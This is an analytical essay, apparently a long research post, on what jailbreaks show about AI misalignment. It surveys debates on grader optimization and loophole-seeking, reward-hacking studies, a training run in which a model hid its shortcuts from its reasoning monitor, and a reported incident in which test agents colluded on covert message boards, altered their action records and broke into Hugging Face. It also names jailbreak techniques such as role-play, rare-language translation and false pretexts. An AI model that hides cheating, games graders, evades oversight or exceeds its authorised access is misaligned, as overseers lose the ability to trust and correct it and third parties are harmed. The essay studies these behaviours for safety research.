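Pope and Yudkowsky both want to avoid building a hostile AI in the first place, as the non-adversarial principle requires, though Pope notes that Yudkowsky thinks this is much harder than Pope does. Pope also acknowledges that a badly misaligned AI would be a clever adversary. But it would become one only after the attempt to give it good values had failed, and the ease of jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't show how likely that failure is.

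### Jailbreaks as a way of controlling AI

Later in 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose went further in *AI is easy to control*, where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. They wrote that the argument from jailbreaks made no sense, "because jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, quoted this line in a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) and said it was hard to understand.

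Marks gave the example of a developer who wants a model that never says anything racist, whatever the input. If an attacker can easily find a prompt that makes the model say something racist, the developer has failed to align the model, even if the attacker has succeeded in doing so. Marks added that models keep some tendencies from pretraining, such as continuing a text in whatever way is plausible, and that removing the unwanted ones is part of the developer's job.

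A commenter called Noosphere89 defended the essay, arguing that jailbreaks show people can still control the model, because a jailbreak needs a human to carry it out. The post that described jailbreaking as a tug-of-war had made a similar point. According to that post, a chatbot usually obeys whichever side steered it last, so concluding from jailbreaks that chatbots are inherently hard to control would be like concluding from a game of ping-pong that the balls have an inner tendency to reverse direction.

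The developer trains the model before the user writes the prompt, so with safety training alone the user always has the advantage of acting last. If a model obeys whoever addressed it last, its developer can't set reliable limits. An output classifier lets the developer act after the user, which may be one reason it helps.

The two sides use "control" in different senses. Belrose and Pope ask whether people can steer an AI, and Marks asks whether the people responsible for it can. Jailbreaks suggest that people can steer an AI, but those responsible for the chatbots of 2023 often couldn't. This leaves open what an AI would do if nobody were steering it towards a forbidden result.

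Some people who fear AI don't want to use jailbreaks as evidence. In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Mikhail Samin (2023) agreed that some people argue from jailbreaks but said that this was "not an argument of the x-risk community", meaning those who worry about human extinction. Samin was worried about superhuman systems with the wrong goals, and thought that controlling weaker systems was little evidence that people could control superhuman ones. By the same reasoning, failing to control weaker systems is little evidence of danger. Samin is right about the arguments that came before chatbots, which don't depend on them. But Scott Alexander did treat ChatGPT's failures as a reason to worry about later AI.

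### An agent with a goal of its own

Pope's objection is strongest for a chatbot that answers a question and stops. A reader of Pope's post replied that a language model agent with a lasting goal would have a reason to jailbreak itself. Whatever the goal was, getting around its rules would be useful whenever they excluded an effective way of reaching it. If developers noticed this behavior and trained against it, they would also select for agents that hid it. The reader didn't find ChatGPT's stated dislike of jailbreaks very reassuring, because ChatGPT had no lasting goal that could conflict with that dislike.

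In the post that Marks commented on, Byrnes describes an AI of this kind. It wants some outcome as badly as a person might want to get out of debt, and it will invent new tools and try unusual solutions to achieve it. Byrnes expects such an AI to escape human control permanently if it is capable enough and this desire is stronger than its habits of obedience. He also expects someone to build one, because some people will decide that it is the best way to get what they badly want.

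Byrnes also objected that Belrose and Pope had used facts about language models as evidence about all future AI. An AI that kept learning as it worked, for example, would change during every safety test, so the results might no longer apply to it. Belrose answered in the comments that their arguments required only that developers could adjust a future AI's internal workings directly, not that it resemble a language model. Belrose also thought developers could include the continued learning in their tests.

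The reader and Byrnes both say it matters whether the AI cares more about its goal or about following its rules. An agent that cared enough about a rule would lose something by its own standards if it broke it. So a lasting goal gives an AI a reason to look for loopholes only if it treats its rules mainly as obstacles.

### The two children

In 2022 Alex Turner and Garrett Baker illustrated this difference with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well. Turner and Baker call the boy value-child in the first case and evaluation-child in the second.

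At first the boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and, without realizing it, gives slightly higher marks to plans that involve the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. As he becomes much smarter than she is, he searches his mental model of her for mistakes and discovers that if he writes certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a mark of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to look for such a trick, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

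Evaluation-child is an example of what Turner and Baker call grader optimization. One part of a system proposes plans and another part grades them. The first part's only goal is a high grade, so it will search for plans that fool the grader, which is an extreme form of the optimizer's curse. Turner and Baker doubt that anyone can build a grader that would withstand this search, and they call designs that need one doomed. But they don't think alignment requires such a design.

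In a follow-up, Turner argued that value-child's values needn't be flawless, because he uses them to guide his search for plans rather than trying to maximize them. Turner's example, which is very close to Pope's test, is a man who is kind except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he can stay away and try to change.

A jailbreak resembles what evaluation-child does, except that the attacker is in the child's position and the chatbot is in the mother's. The safeguard, whether it is a classifier or the model's own training to refuse, in effect grades each request, and the attacker searches for a harmful one that it wrongly passes. Unlike evaluation-child, which wants the high mark for its own sake, most attackers only want the answer. Still, jailbreaks are good evidence for Turner and Baker's premise that a learned grader breaks when something searches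 for its mistakes, though they are hardly any evidence about whether a future AI would be more like evaluation-child or value-child.

### Which child does training produce?

Marks worried about this question too. Developers reward answers that look good to human raters, which isn't quite the same as rewarding good answers. Suppose that during training, users press a thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy. The model could come to value either happy users or pressed buttons, and Marks commented that it isn't obvious which. If it valued pressed buttons, it would have a reason to deceive the people pressing them.

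Pope thinks that training a network on some objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. Human brains learn partly by predicting what the eyes will see next, but nobody wants to sit in a dark room where every prediction would be right. Pope later admitted that this overstated the case, since people may come to dislike surroundings that are too unpredictable, but stood by the general point.

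Even value-child might exploit a loophole without looking for one. In an online debate about Turner's argument, one participant imagined an AI that values diamonds but whose idea of a diamond also covers a fake that is much easier to make. A good planner trying to get many diamonds might well think of the fake. The AI wouldn't be fooling itself, because the fakes would count by its own standards. The participant compared this to a person who values saving lives and decides to freeze people's heads so that someone can later upload their minds to a computer, even though the person's experience of saving lives had never involved uploading anybody.

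An opponent replied that an AI trained on real diamonds would think about how to make or buy real diamonds, and would have no particular reason to investigate fakes. They did not settle the matter, but the example exposes a weakness in Pope's test, because an AI can avoid an input only if it recognizes that the input would lead it astray.

Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He hopes that rules can work as filters in an AI. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. A filter can be less exact than a target for optimization, just as recognizing cats in photographs takes a less exact idea of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible.

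Carlsmith adds that a filter only has to work on the inputs the AI receives. For example, an image classifier can be reliable enough for everyday use, even on unfamiliar pictures, although specially made pictures can fool it. By this standard, a model that people can jailbreak might still be safe to use as an agent, as long as neither an attacker nor the model itself exposes it to the inputs that break it.

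But Carlsmith considers the nearest unblocked strategy a real worry for AIs that pursue long-term goals. If such an AI is motivated not to lie, it may still find a way to gain power that doesn't quite count as lying, and its goal will keep giving it a reason to look for loopholes in its idea of lying. Carlsmith thinks an AI would pose this danger even if its ideas of virtue were perfectly human. The danger is greatest when the AI has very many routes to power, so developers should also restrict what it can do.

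The comparison with jailbreaks is strongest here because a search tests a filter where it is weakest, whether the search is driven by the AI's own goal or by a stranger typing prompts. A filter that strangers can easily get round is therefore unreliable if the AI's goal ever conflicts with it.

### The two searches compared

| | A person jailbreaking a chatbot | An AI working against its own safeguards |
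|---|---|---|
| Who searches | A user, or a program that the user runs | The AI that the safeguards are meant to restrain |
| What the search is for | An answer the developer has forbidden | A way to reach the AI's goal that the safeguards don't stop |
| What it searches over | Prompts | Plans, including any action the AI can take |
| Feedback | The chatbot's replies, and sometimes a score | Mostly the AI's own predictions of what would happen |
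| Number of tries | Often thousands | Many in thought, but perhaps very few in practice |
| Who can patch | The developer, once it learns of the jailbreak | The developer, if it notices and is still in control |
| Cost of a failed try | Usually nothing, sometimes a banned account | Possibly retraining or shutdown |
| Cost if the safeguard fails | Usually one bad answer, at worst help with a serious crime | Possibly a loss of control that nobody can reverse |

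The right-hand column describes the AI of the older arguments, and a real system might match only some of it.

Some of these differences make jailbreaking the easier task, since an attacker can keep trying after failing. An AI planning to evade its operators would have to find most of its mistakes before acting, so an attacker's success over thousands of tries is poor evidence about whether an AI would succeed in one or two. How much this protects people depends on how well the AI can predict the result of a plan without trying it, and on whether its operators can read its reasoning while it plans.

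Other differences favour the AI. A jailbreaker can only send input to the chatbot. An agent with tools may be able to run programs, write to people or pass work to other AI systems, so it has many more options than any list of prohibited prompts would cover. It could also jailbreak the other systems it works with. It would then be an attacker itself, and the evidence from chatbots would apply to it directly.

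Human jailbreaks are also easier to patch, because people post them online, where developers can collect them and train against them. An AI that had found a way past its safeguards and wanted to keep using it would have a reason to hide it. Developers would then see only the failed attempts, and could easily mistake months without a known breach for evidence that the safeguards work.

The two cases differ most in what happens when a safeguard fails. Even after the reported jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension, the developer added a new classifier and put the model back on sale. Developers normally respond to jailbreaks with this kind of repair, which is possible only if they survive their mistakes and remain in charge afterwards.

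### Are jailbreaks a nearest unblocked strategy?

A LessWrong user asked for real examples of the nearest unblocked strategy and suggested jailbreaks as a decent one. Someone replied that this felt wrong because the human, not the AI, was optimizing for loopholes. The user answered that a language model is optimizing to predict the next token, and its makers add a constraint, such as not explaining how to hotwire a car. On this view, telling the model that everyone is an actor on a stage gets around the constraint, and the model goes back to predicting text. But the user conceded that in some sense the human was exploiting the loophole.

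The concession seems right. Pope observes that water runs downhill but never digs out a lakebed to get lower. Pope likewise sees predicting text as something language models do, rather than something they want. When an attacker uses a jailbreak to remove the refusal, the model goes back to continuing text, much as water runs through a gap that someone has made in a dam.

The doubter offered a better example from research on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researcher Ofria wanted to get rid of mutations that made the organisms copy faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognize the inputs used in the test and to stop copying when those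 inputs appeared.

Ofria then made the test use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform these only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could then copy faster in the normal environment. Selection for fast copying continued after each patch and produced a new way around it, without any outside attacker.

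Another participant suggested that any case of an AI gaming its instructions would qualify. The user wanted a narrower kind of case, in which someone blocks one way of cheating and the same system then finds another. Jailbreaks only partly meet that standard.

Two of Arbital's three preconditions clearly hold. The domain is rich, since nobody can list all the ways to phrase a request. Nobody can specify exactly which answers are acceptable either, as the argument over whether Fable 5 should fix insecure code showed.

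The remaining precondition is that something chooses actions for their consequences, or runs another kind of search in which an option similar to a blocked one would work just as well. An attacker does this, but a chatbot in an ordinary conversation doesn't, at least not to get past its own rules. If the attacker and the chatbot count as one system, that system meets the precondition, but the human is the part of it that wants the forbidden result.

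The argument also requires that after someone blocks one solution, the same search finds a similar one. Attackers often do this. For example, small changes of wording revived many of the jailbreaks that OpenAI's November 2023 update had weakened. But in Arbital's story, the programmers change what the AI wants, so after each penalty it prefers to avoid what they penalized. A patch to ChatGPT changes only which attacks succeed, and the attacker still wants the same thing as before.

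A developer can't retrain its users to stop wanting forbidden answers, so it has to keep strengthening the safeguards or make attacks take more effort than they're worth. If the attacker is the AI itself, the developer can also try to change the goal that makes the loophole attractive. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether that would be easier, and jailbreaks wouldn't settle the question, however many people found.

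To a defender, a human attacker and an AI working against its own safeguards can still look alike. Williams-King and colleagues attribute jailbreaks, reward hacking and loss of control to developers' habit of patching the particular failures they have seen while leaving many similar ones open. That is a fair description of much work on safeguards, and a developer with this habit would be badly prepared for an AI that did look for loopholes. But a shared weakness in the defences doesn't show that the attackers are alike, and a person getting past a safeguard is no evidence that the AI wants to.

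## Do AI systems look for loopholes without a human attacker?

Ofria's digital organisms evolved a way around his rule against fast copying, and then a way around his patch, with no human attacker involved. They stopped copying during the test that enforced the rule, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) compares to playing dead in front of a predator.

Mutation produced variants, and selection kept the fast copiers that the test missed. This blind search was enough to find the gaps in the test, even though no organism understood it or planned to beat it. The paper collects anecdotes requested from researchers, so the case is evidence that this can happen but not of how often it does.

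Reinforcement learning is also a search that keeps behaviour that scores well, so it can favour models that exploit loopholes, even though Pope may well have been right that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. Newer models also work as agents that take many steps towards a goal and can come across loopholes on the way.

### Reward hacking in current models

A model is reward hacking when it scores well on its training or test measure without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding model might write the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem.

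*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited loopholes in tasks that required tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. The highest rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with extra reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares that rate with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The extra training probably made the model more likely to exploit loopholes, though the evidence is one pair of models on one test.

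Newer models differ even more. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that in tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one of the 25 scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

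These percentages can't be compared across tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four kinds of loopholes in 21 games and found that a model's cheating in one setting didn't predict its cheating in another. Some of the loopholes were also much easier to find than others.

Some reward hacking might be just a crude habit left over from training. *Why do models task game* tested this idea, mainly on DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one experiment, the model had to make a chart-drawing program run in under 150 milliseconds without changing the picture. Most models manage this about one time in three. The instructions told the model to undo its changes if it failed, but they also said that the automatic check on speed and appearance was not working.

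In two of 77 runs, the model broke the picture to reach the target, noted that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this, and submitted the work as a success. In one of these runs, it had noticed the gap in the checks early on and decided against using it, and had twice reversed changes that altered the picture. After more than 100 steps, it had a version that left the picture intact and took 224 milliseconds, and a broken one that took 143. It submitted the broken one with a description that didn't mention the damage.

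The researchers found that the model's cheating depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. A fixed habit wouldn't depend on these beliefs. The researchers claim only that beliefs about oversight can cause cheating, not that such beliefs explain most of it. Two runs in 77 is also a low rate.

If a model cheats less when it expects someone to check, tests will make it look more honest than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and told them, in one added sentence, that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without the sentence. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with an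 exploitable scoring flaw.

This looks a lot like playing dead, but a model that is merely good at following hints would also cheat less, because the added sentence suggests that the tester disapproves of shortcuts. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Anthropic's audits give some support to the less innocent explanation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by its model Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

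### Google's misplaced penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

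Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, since the comparison covers only how often the model mentioned them.

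To help explain the result, suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average, and mentioning a shortcut loses 8.

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 6 |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 10 |

The developers want the penalty to move the model from the first row to the second. But the third row scores higher and differs from the first by only a few missing words, so training that favours high scores will tend to move the model there. This closely matches Arbital's description of the nearest unblocked strategy, because the penalty blocks one option but leaves the incentive for it unchanged and doesn't cover a similar option.

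As with the organisms, the search happens through selection, so the model needn't have intended to hide anything. The move was also incomplete, because the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a similar penalty on a model's reasoning in earlier OpenAI research, from 2025, reduced cheating without ending it, and mentions of cheating disappeared from the reasoning. Such mentions help developers detect cheating. In the same research, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

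### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent has to break into a practice program using one particular flaw. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure.

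METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters for hacking requests switched off.

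Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they got each answer, so they spent the next days looking for ways to make their answers look legitimately obtained, including altering the records of their own actions. OpenAI wasn't running that check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers.

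So an imagined safeguard was enough to redirect the agents' search. They already had a way to get the score, but they thought a rule blocked it, so they looked for a version it wouldn't block.

OpenAI's real safeguards had a similar history. Agents gained administrator access to an internal system in late June. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked to fix the flaw, erased the old message board and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. New boards appeared within about a day, and by 13 July agents had administrator access again.

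Early accounts of the attack, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, held that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded that they mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their exercises had no solution. They also acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and because they were inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

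METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its counts. The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, though copies of that model had taken part in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Models also leave things out of their written reasoning. In the Anthropic experiment that Naru News describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using a planted hint only about a quarter of the time.

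Critics also dispute how independent the investigation was. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the seven questions, could remove non-public information, and gave the investigators no access to the main model. One commenter on LessWrong's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, but praised what the investigators had done under those terms. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigation did not answer the question most useful for assessing the older arguments.

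### Training, impossible tasks and short-lived goals

Sceptics can say that the agents did only what their training had rewarded. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero supports this, as does OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. One researcher told METR that the agents had also learned to collaborate in some training tasks. This explanation is compatible with the older arguments about Goodhart's law, according to which selecting hard for a flawed measure will favour whatever exploits the flaw, whether or not an AI invents its own goal. Training that rewards cheating is an example of such selection.

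This reading does make the problem look more fixable. If training produces the habit, better training can reduce it, and the low rates for some recent models suggest that it has, at least in tests. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, automated researchers closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking in a small model. Researchers have only recently begun to measure which parts of training encourage the habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposed a formal method in December.

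Another sceptical reading is that the tasks encouraged cheating, since an agent told to hack something, with no honest way to succeed, is more likely to cheat than one writing a spreadsheet. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and one commenter on LessWrong wanted the benchmark retired for that reason. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%, which fits this reading.

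That explains when the agents looked for loopholes, but it is a weak excuse for what they did. They had permission to attack a practice program, not another company. Impossible tasks will also come up in ordinary work, because people often don't know that what they ask for can't be done. In the chart experiment, the model had an honest alternative and rarely cheated, so giving agents an acceptable way to fail may help a lot.

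These systems may also have lacked a lasting aim. The ExploitGym agents were apparently trying to pass an exercise, and each had a limited budget for it. The AI that Byrnes describes differs from them because it would have a reason to resist correction for as long as its goal lasted. But an AI can look for loopholes in pursuit of a short-lived goal. Some agents even risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others, and one running low on budget handed its notes to a successor with the same exercise.

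### What jailbreaks add

Jailbreaks were once used as a substitute for evidence about AI agents, which nobody had. Reward hacking and the Hugging Face incident are now much better evidence of whether an AI will look for a way around its rules, because no person directed the search for a loophole in those cases.

Jailbreaks are still better evidence of how well safeguards withstand a search for loopholes. Many tests of reward hacking plant an easy loophole and count how many models use it, so they provide little evidence of how a well-built safeguard would do. Jailbreak researchers have attacked the same defence thousands of times and measured the effort needed to break it. AISI, for example, reported that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours.

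A model that a user can jailbreak with a prompt may be just as easy for another agent to persuade, with no human attacker involved. On the message board, agents assigned work to one another, and some pressed others to sacrifice their own exercises. METR notes that the agents may have treated these messages as instructions. At least one agent refused, reasoning that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away.

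## Do easy jailbreaks show strong search or weak safety training?

Many jailbreaks took almost no search. Someone who gets past a safeguard with one of the first 16 ideas they try has applied only about four bits of selection. According to the older arguments, a strong search will beat a safeguard that holds up in ordinary use. A safeguard that fails against a weak search would have failed even if those arguments were wrong, so its failure is little evidence for them.

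The safeguards may have been so weak because training taught models to recognize certain kinds of request but not the rule behind them. Other possible reasons are that attackers deceived the model or got it to play a character, or that the developers hadn't tried very hard to prevent jailbreaks.

### Narrow cues instead of the rule

In the LessWrong post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, Andreoletti (2026) attributes jailbreaks to a failure of training. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well follows another objective that produces the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

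The post considers only unambiguous requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe or for help hacking a hospital. This rules out several other explanations for jailbreaks. A model that has read much of the internet can tell that people would disapprove of an answer. No human rater marked such recipes as good answers, so the training feedback was correct. Companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to prevent these answers, or at least to appear to. Yet attackers have succeeded by translating the request into a rare language, putting it in the past tense or placing it inside a data file. Anyone who understood the rule against helping people cause serious harm would still recognize these requests as harmful. Andreoletti infers that the models probably understood the rule but learned narrow substitutes for it, so they refuse only requests like those in training.

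Soon after ChatGPT's release, a commenter on LessWrong had suggested how this could happen. To predict internet text, a model learns general knowledge that many parts of the network use. When developers then train it not to use some of that knowledge, the easiest change to find may be a small patch that covers only the usual way of asking. The patch might not cover a request for a poem about hotwiring a car. The commenter admitted that nobody could check this. Another commenter pointed out that such training used very little feedback. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens of text, while WebGPT, a version that OpenAI trained to look up answers online, used about 20,000 human comparisons.

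Andreoletti argues against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up human values fairly easily because those values are all over their training data. If that were true, Andreoletti argues, a rule against helping with obvious serious harm should be one of the easiest to teach, because it is simple and common in the data, and developers have reinforced it for years.

Defenders of the view may not accept that it predicts resistance to attackers. *Alignment will happen by default* asks why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over if they never have before, and that question is about what models do on their own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face challenge that argument more directly than any jailbreak does, though what they did fell far short of taking over.

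In a footnote, Andreoletti concedes that an end to jailbreaks would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because solving a problem after years of trial and error doesn't show that it was easy. This position is consistent and still allows for contrary evidence. The test was whether refusals would generalize without much patching, so a chatbot that had refused harmful requests in every language and format from the start would have been strong evidence for alignment by default. By the same reasoning, one more jailbreak in 2026 adds little to what the early ones showed.

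### A different character

The commenter who had misremembered Wolf and colleagues' theorem objected that Andreoletti treats a language model as a single agent. The commenter argued that a model can simulate many characters, and that only a character, not the whole model, can be aligned or misaligned. On this view, when an attacker tells the model to play someone who ignores all rules, the helpful assistant keeps its values but is no longer the character answering.

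*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the theory behind this reply. On this theory, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of the evidence is that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, as though it had inferred what sort of character would write such code. This mostly doesn't happen when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. The paper leaves open how complete the theory is, and in particular whether a model might have goals that don't belong to the Assistant.

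In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly three open models stay in the assistant role. They recorded the models' internal activity while the models played hundreds of characters and while they answered normally. The difference in average activity between the two gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. Jailbreaks that assigned a character drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked plainly.

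The researchers then stopped two of the models from drifting too far from the Assistant. If h is the model's internal activity at some layer, v the axis (with length 1) and τ a minimum, they replaced h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h extends along v. If τ is 5 and the activity measures 2 along the axis, the formula raises it to 5. If it measures 7, nothing changes. Applied at several layers, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. A shift of character therefore seems to cause much of the harm in these jailbreaks, but it may not explain the rest.

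Andreoletti replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. If models do consist of characters, Andreoletti argued, alignment by default has to predict both that developers can easily train a good character and that they can easily make it dominant, even when attackers try to displace it. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second prediction but weaker evidence against the first, because some don't involve a change of character. The commenter agreed that the second prediction was "rather false", so by this point they disagreed more about what to call the failure than about what had happened.

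The reply about characters also doesn't address the possibility that the model itself is misaligned. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* distinguishes the alignment of a simulated character from that of the model simulating it. In its thought experiment, a model contains a schemer that predicts text accurately during training, and plays every character asked of it, until it can safely pursue its own goal. Some readers thought such a schemer was too complicated for training to produce. Jailbreaks give no evidence about whether a model contains one, because the attacker only changes which character the model plays.

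### An honest model that believes a lie

The same commenter argued that many other jailbreaks are confidence tricks. The attacker invents a situation in which answering would be right, for example by posing as a grieving grandchild who wants to hear a recipe their grandmother used to recite. The assistant's moral reasoning may be fine, but it accepts a story that almost no person would believe. The commenter took the success of these tricks as a sign that models have learned some morality, since a moral excuse wouldn't persuade a model that had learned none. Another reader compared the model to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, who destroys a planet in what he believes is a simulation.

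A third participant answered that a person who knows murder is wrong but lets someone talk them into it is unethical. The participant also said that jailbreaks don't generally work by making a model believe something false. The two then disagreed about how common each kind of jailbreak is, and neither had figures.

Two facts count against deception as a general explanation. The commenter acknowledged that a carefully tuned jailbreak becomes much less effective when someone paraphrases it. A lie should still work when paraphrased, so the jailbreak must depend partly on its exact wording. And in Ye and colleagues' experiments with fake reasoning, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Deception may still explain jailbreaks in which a believable story makes the request look legitimate.

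### Were the early safeguards half-hearted?

In early 2023 another LessWrong post objected to people posting "prompt injections" (mostly jailbreaks) on Twitter as proof of misalignment. It argued that these failures were misuse, because clever users had engineered them. It added that nobody expects kitchenware to refuse its owner, and that even decent people fall for con artists. The post also suggested that OpenAI probably didn't much care whether ChatGPT could repeat dangerous instructions. On this account, the safeguards were there to prevent embarrassing answers in normal use. An offensive answer was much less embarrassing for the company if the user had to encode the request to get it, because that user had plainly gone looking for it.

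Commenters disputed the first argument. One wrote that if a company trains a model to refuse and the model complies, the model is misaligned with the company even if it suits the user. But several people saw a difference between jailbreaks and the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had become hostile to users who hadn't tried to provoke it. Neither Microsoft nor its users wanted that hostility, so it looked more like a failure of alignment than jailbreaks did.

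The guess about OpenAI's effort is hard to check. One commenter on ChatGPT's release thought the company believed it was trying hard but had nobody on staff who was creative enough at breaking things. Another replied that OpenAI must have known about such attacks, since they were easy to find and its launch post had warned of harmful answers. Weak protection also made business sense, because people could find most of the forbidden information with a web search.

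Lack of effort is not the whole explanation for easy jailbreaks, since serious effort has not ended them, but it is still a good explanation for some developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that every weakness in the four models it covers belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and concluded that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". A universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $24 to find.

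Weak safety training is a less convincing explanation when companies have tried to prevent jailbreaks. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of starting its tests. Davies said that AISI's attackers had become more sophisticated each time the defenders made progress, and that companies were still "a long way from cracking it". Finding these later jailbreaks took experts whose job is to search for new attacks, so these jailbreaks are better evidence about search than the tricks of 2022.

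Davies recalled that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse. In Anthropic's 2025 test, though, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. A classifier can make a product much safer without teaching the model the rule, so this progress is compatible with Andreoletti's account.

### Are neural networks fragile in general?

Some people see jailbreaks and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network, as signs that neural networks in general are fragile and that AI built from them will fail in unpredictable ways.

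One critic of Yudkowsky's arguments replied that this treats odd exceptions as typical. A well-known exception is the "glitch token", a piece of text that makes a model behave strangely. The critic explained that such tokens were left over from an earlier version of the data, and the model had never trained on them. They were more or less random input to the network, so the failure was an ordinary software error. Networks are sturdy in other ways. When researchers remove part of one, later parts often correct the resulting errors without retraining, and adding random noise to a model's representations of words can even improve its performance.

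These are good reasons to expect networks to survive accidents, but they give little reason to expect them to survive attacks. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 numbers, and each can shift up or down by 0.01. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 1. If an attacker shifts every number in the same direction, the total moves by 100, so a classifier that is robust to noise can still be fragile under attack.

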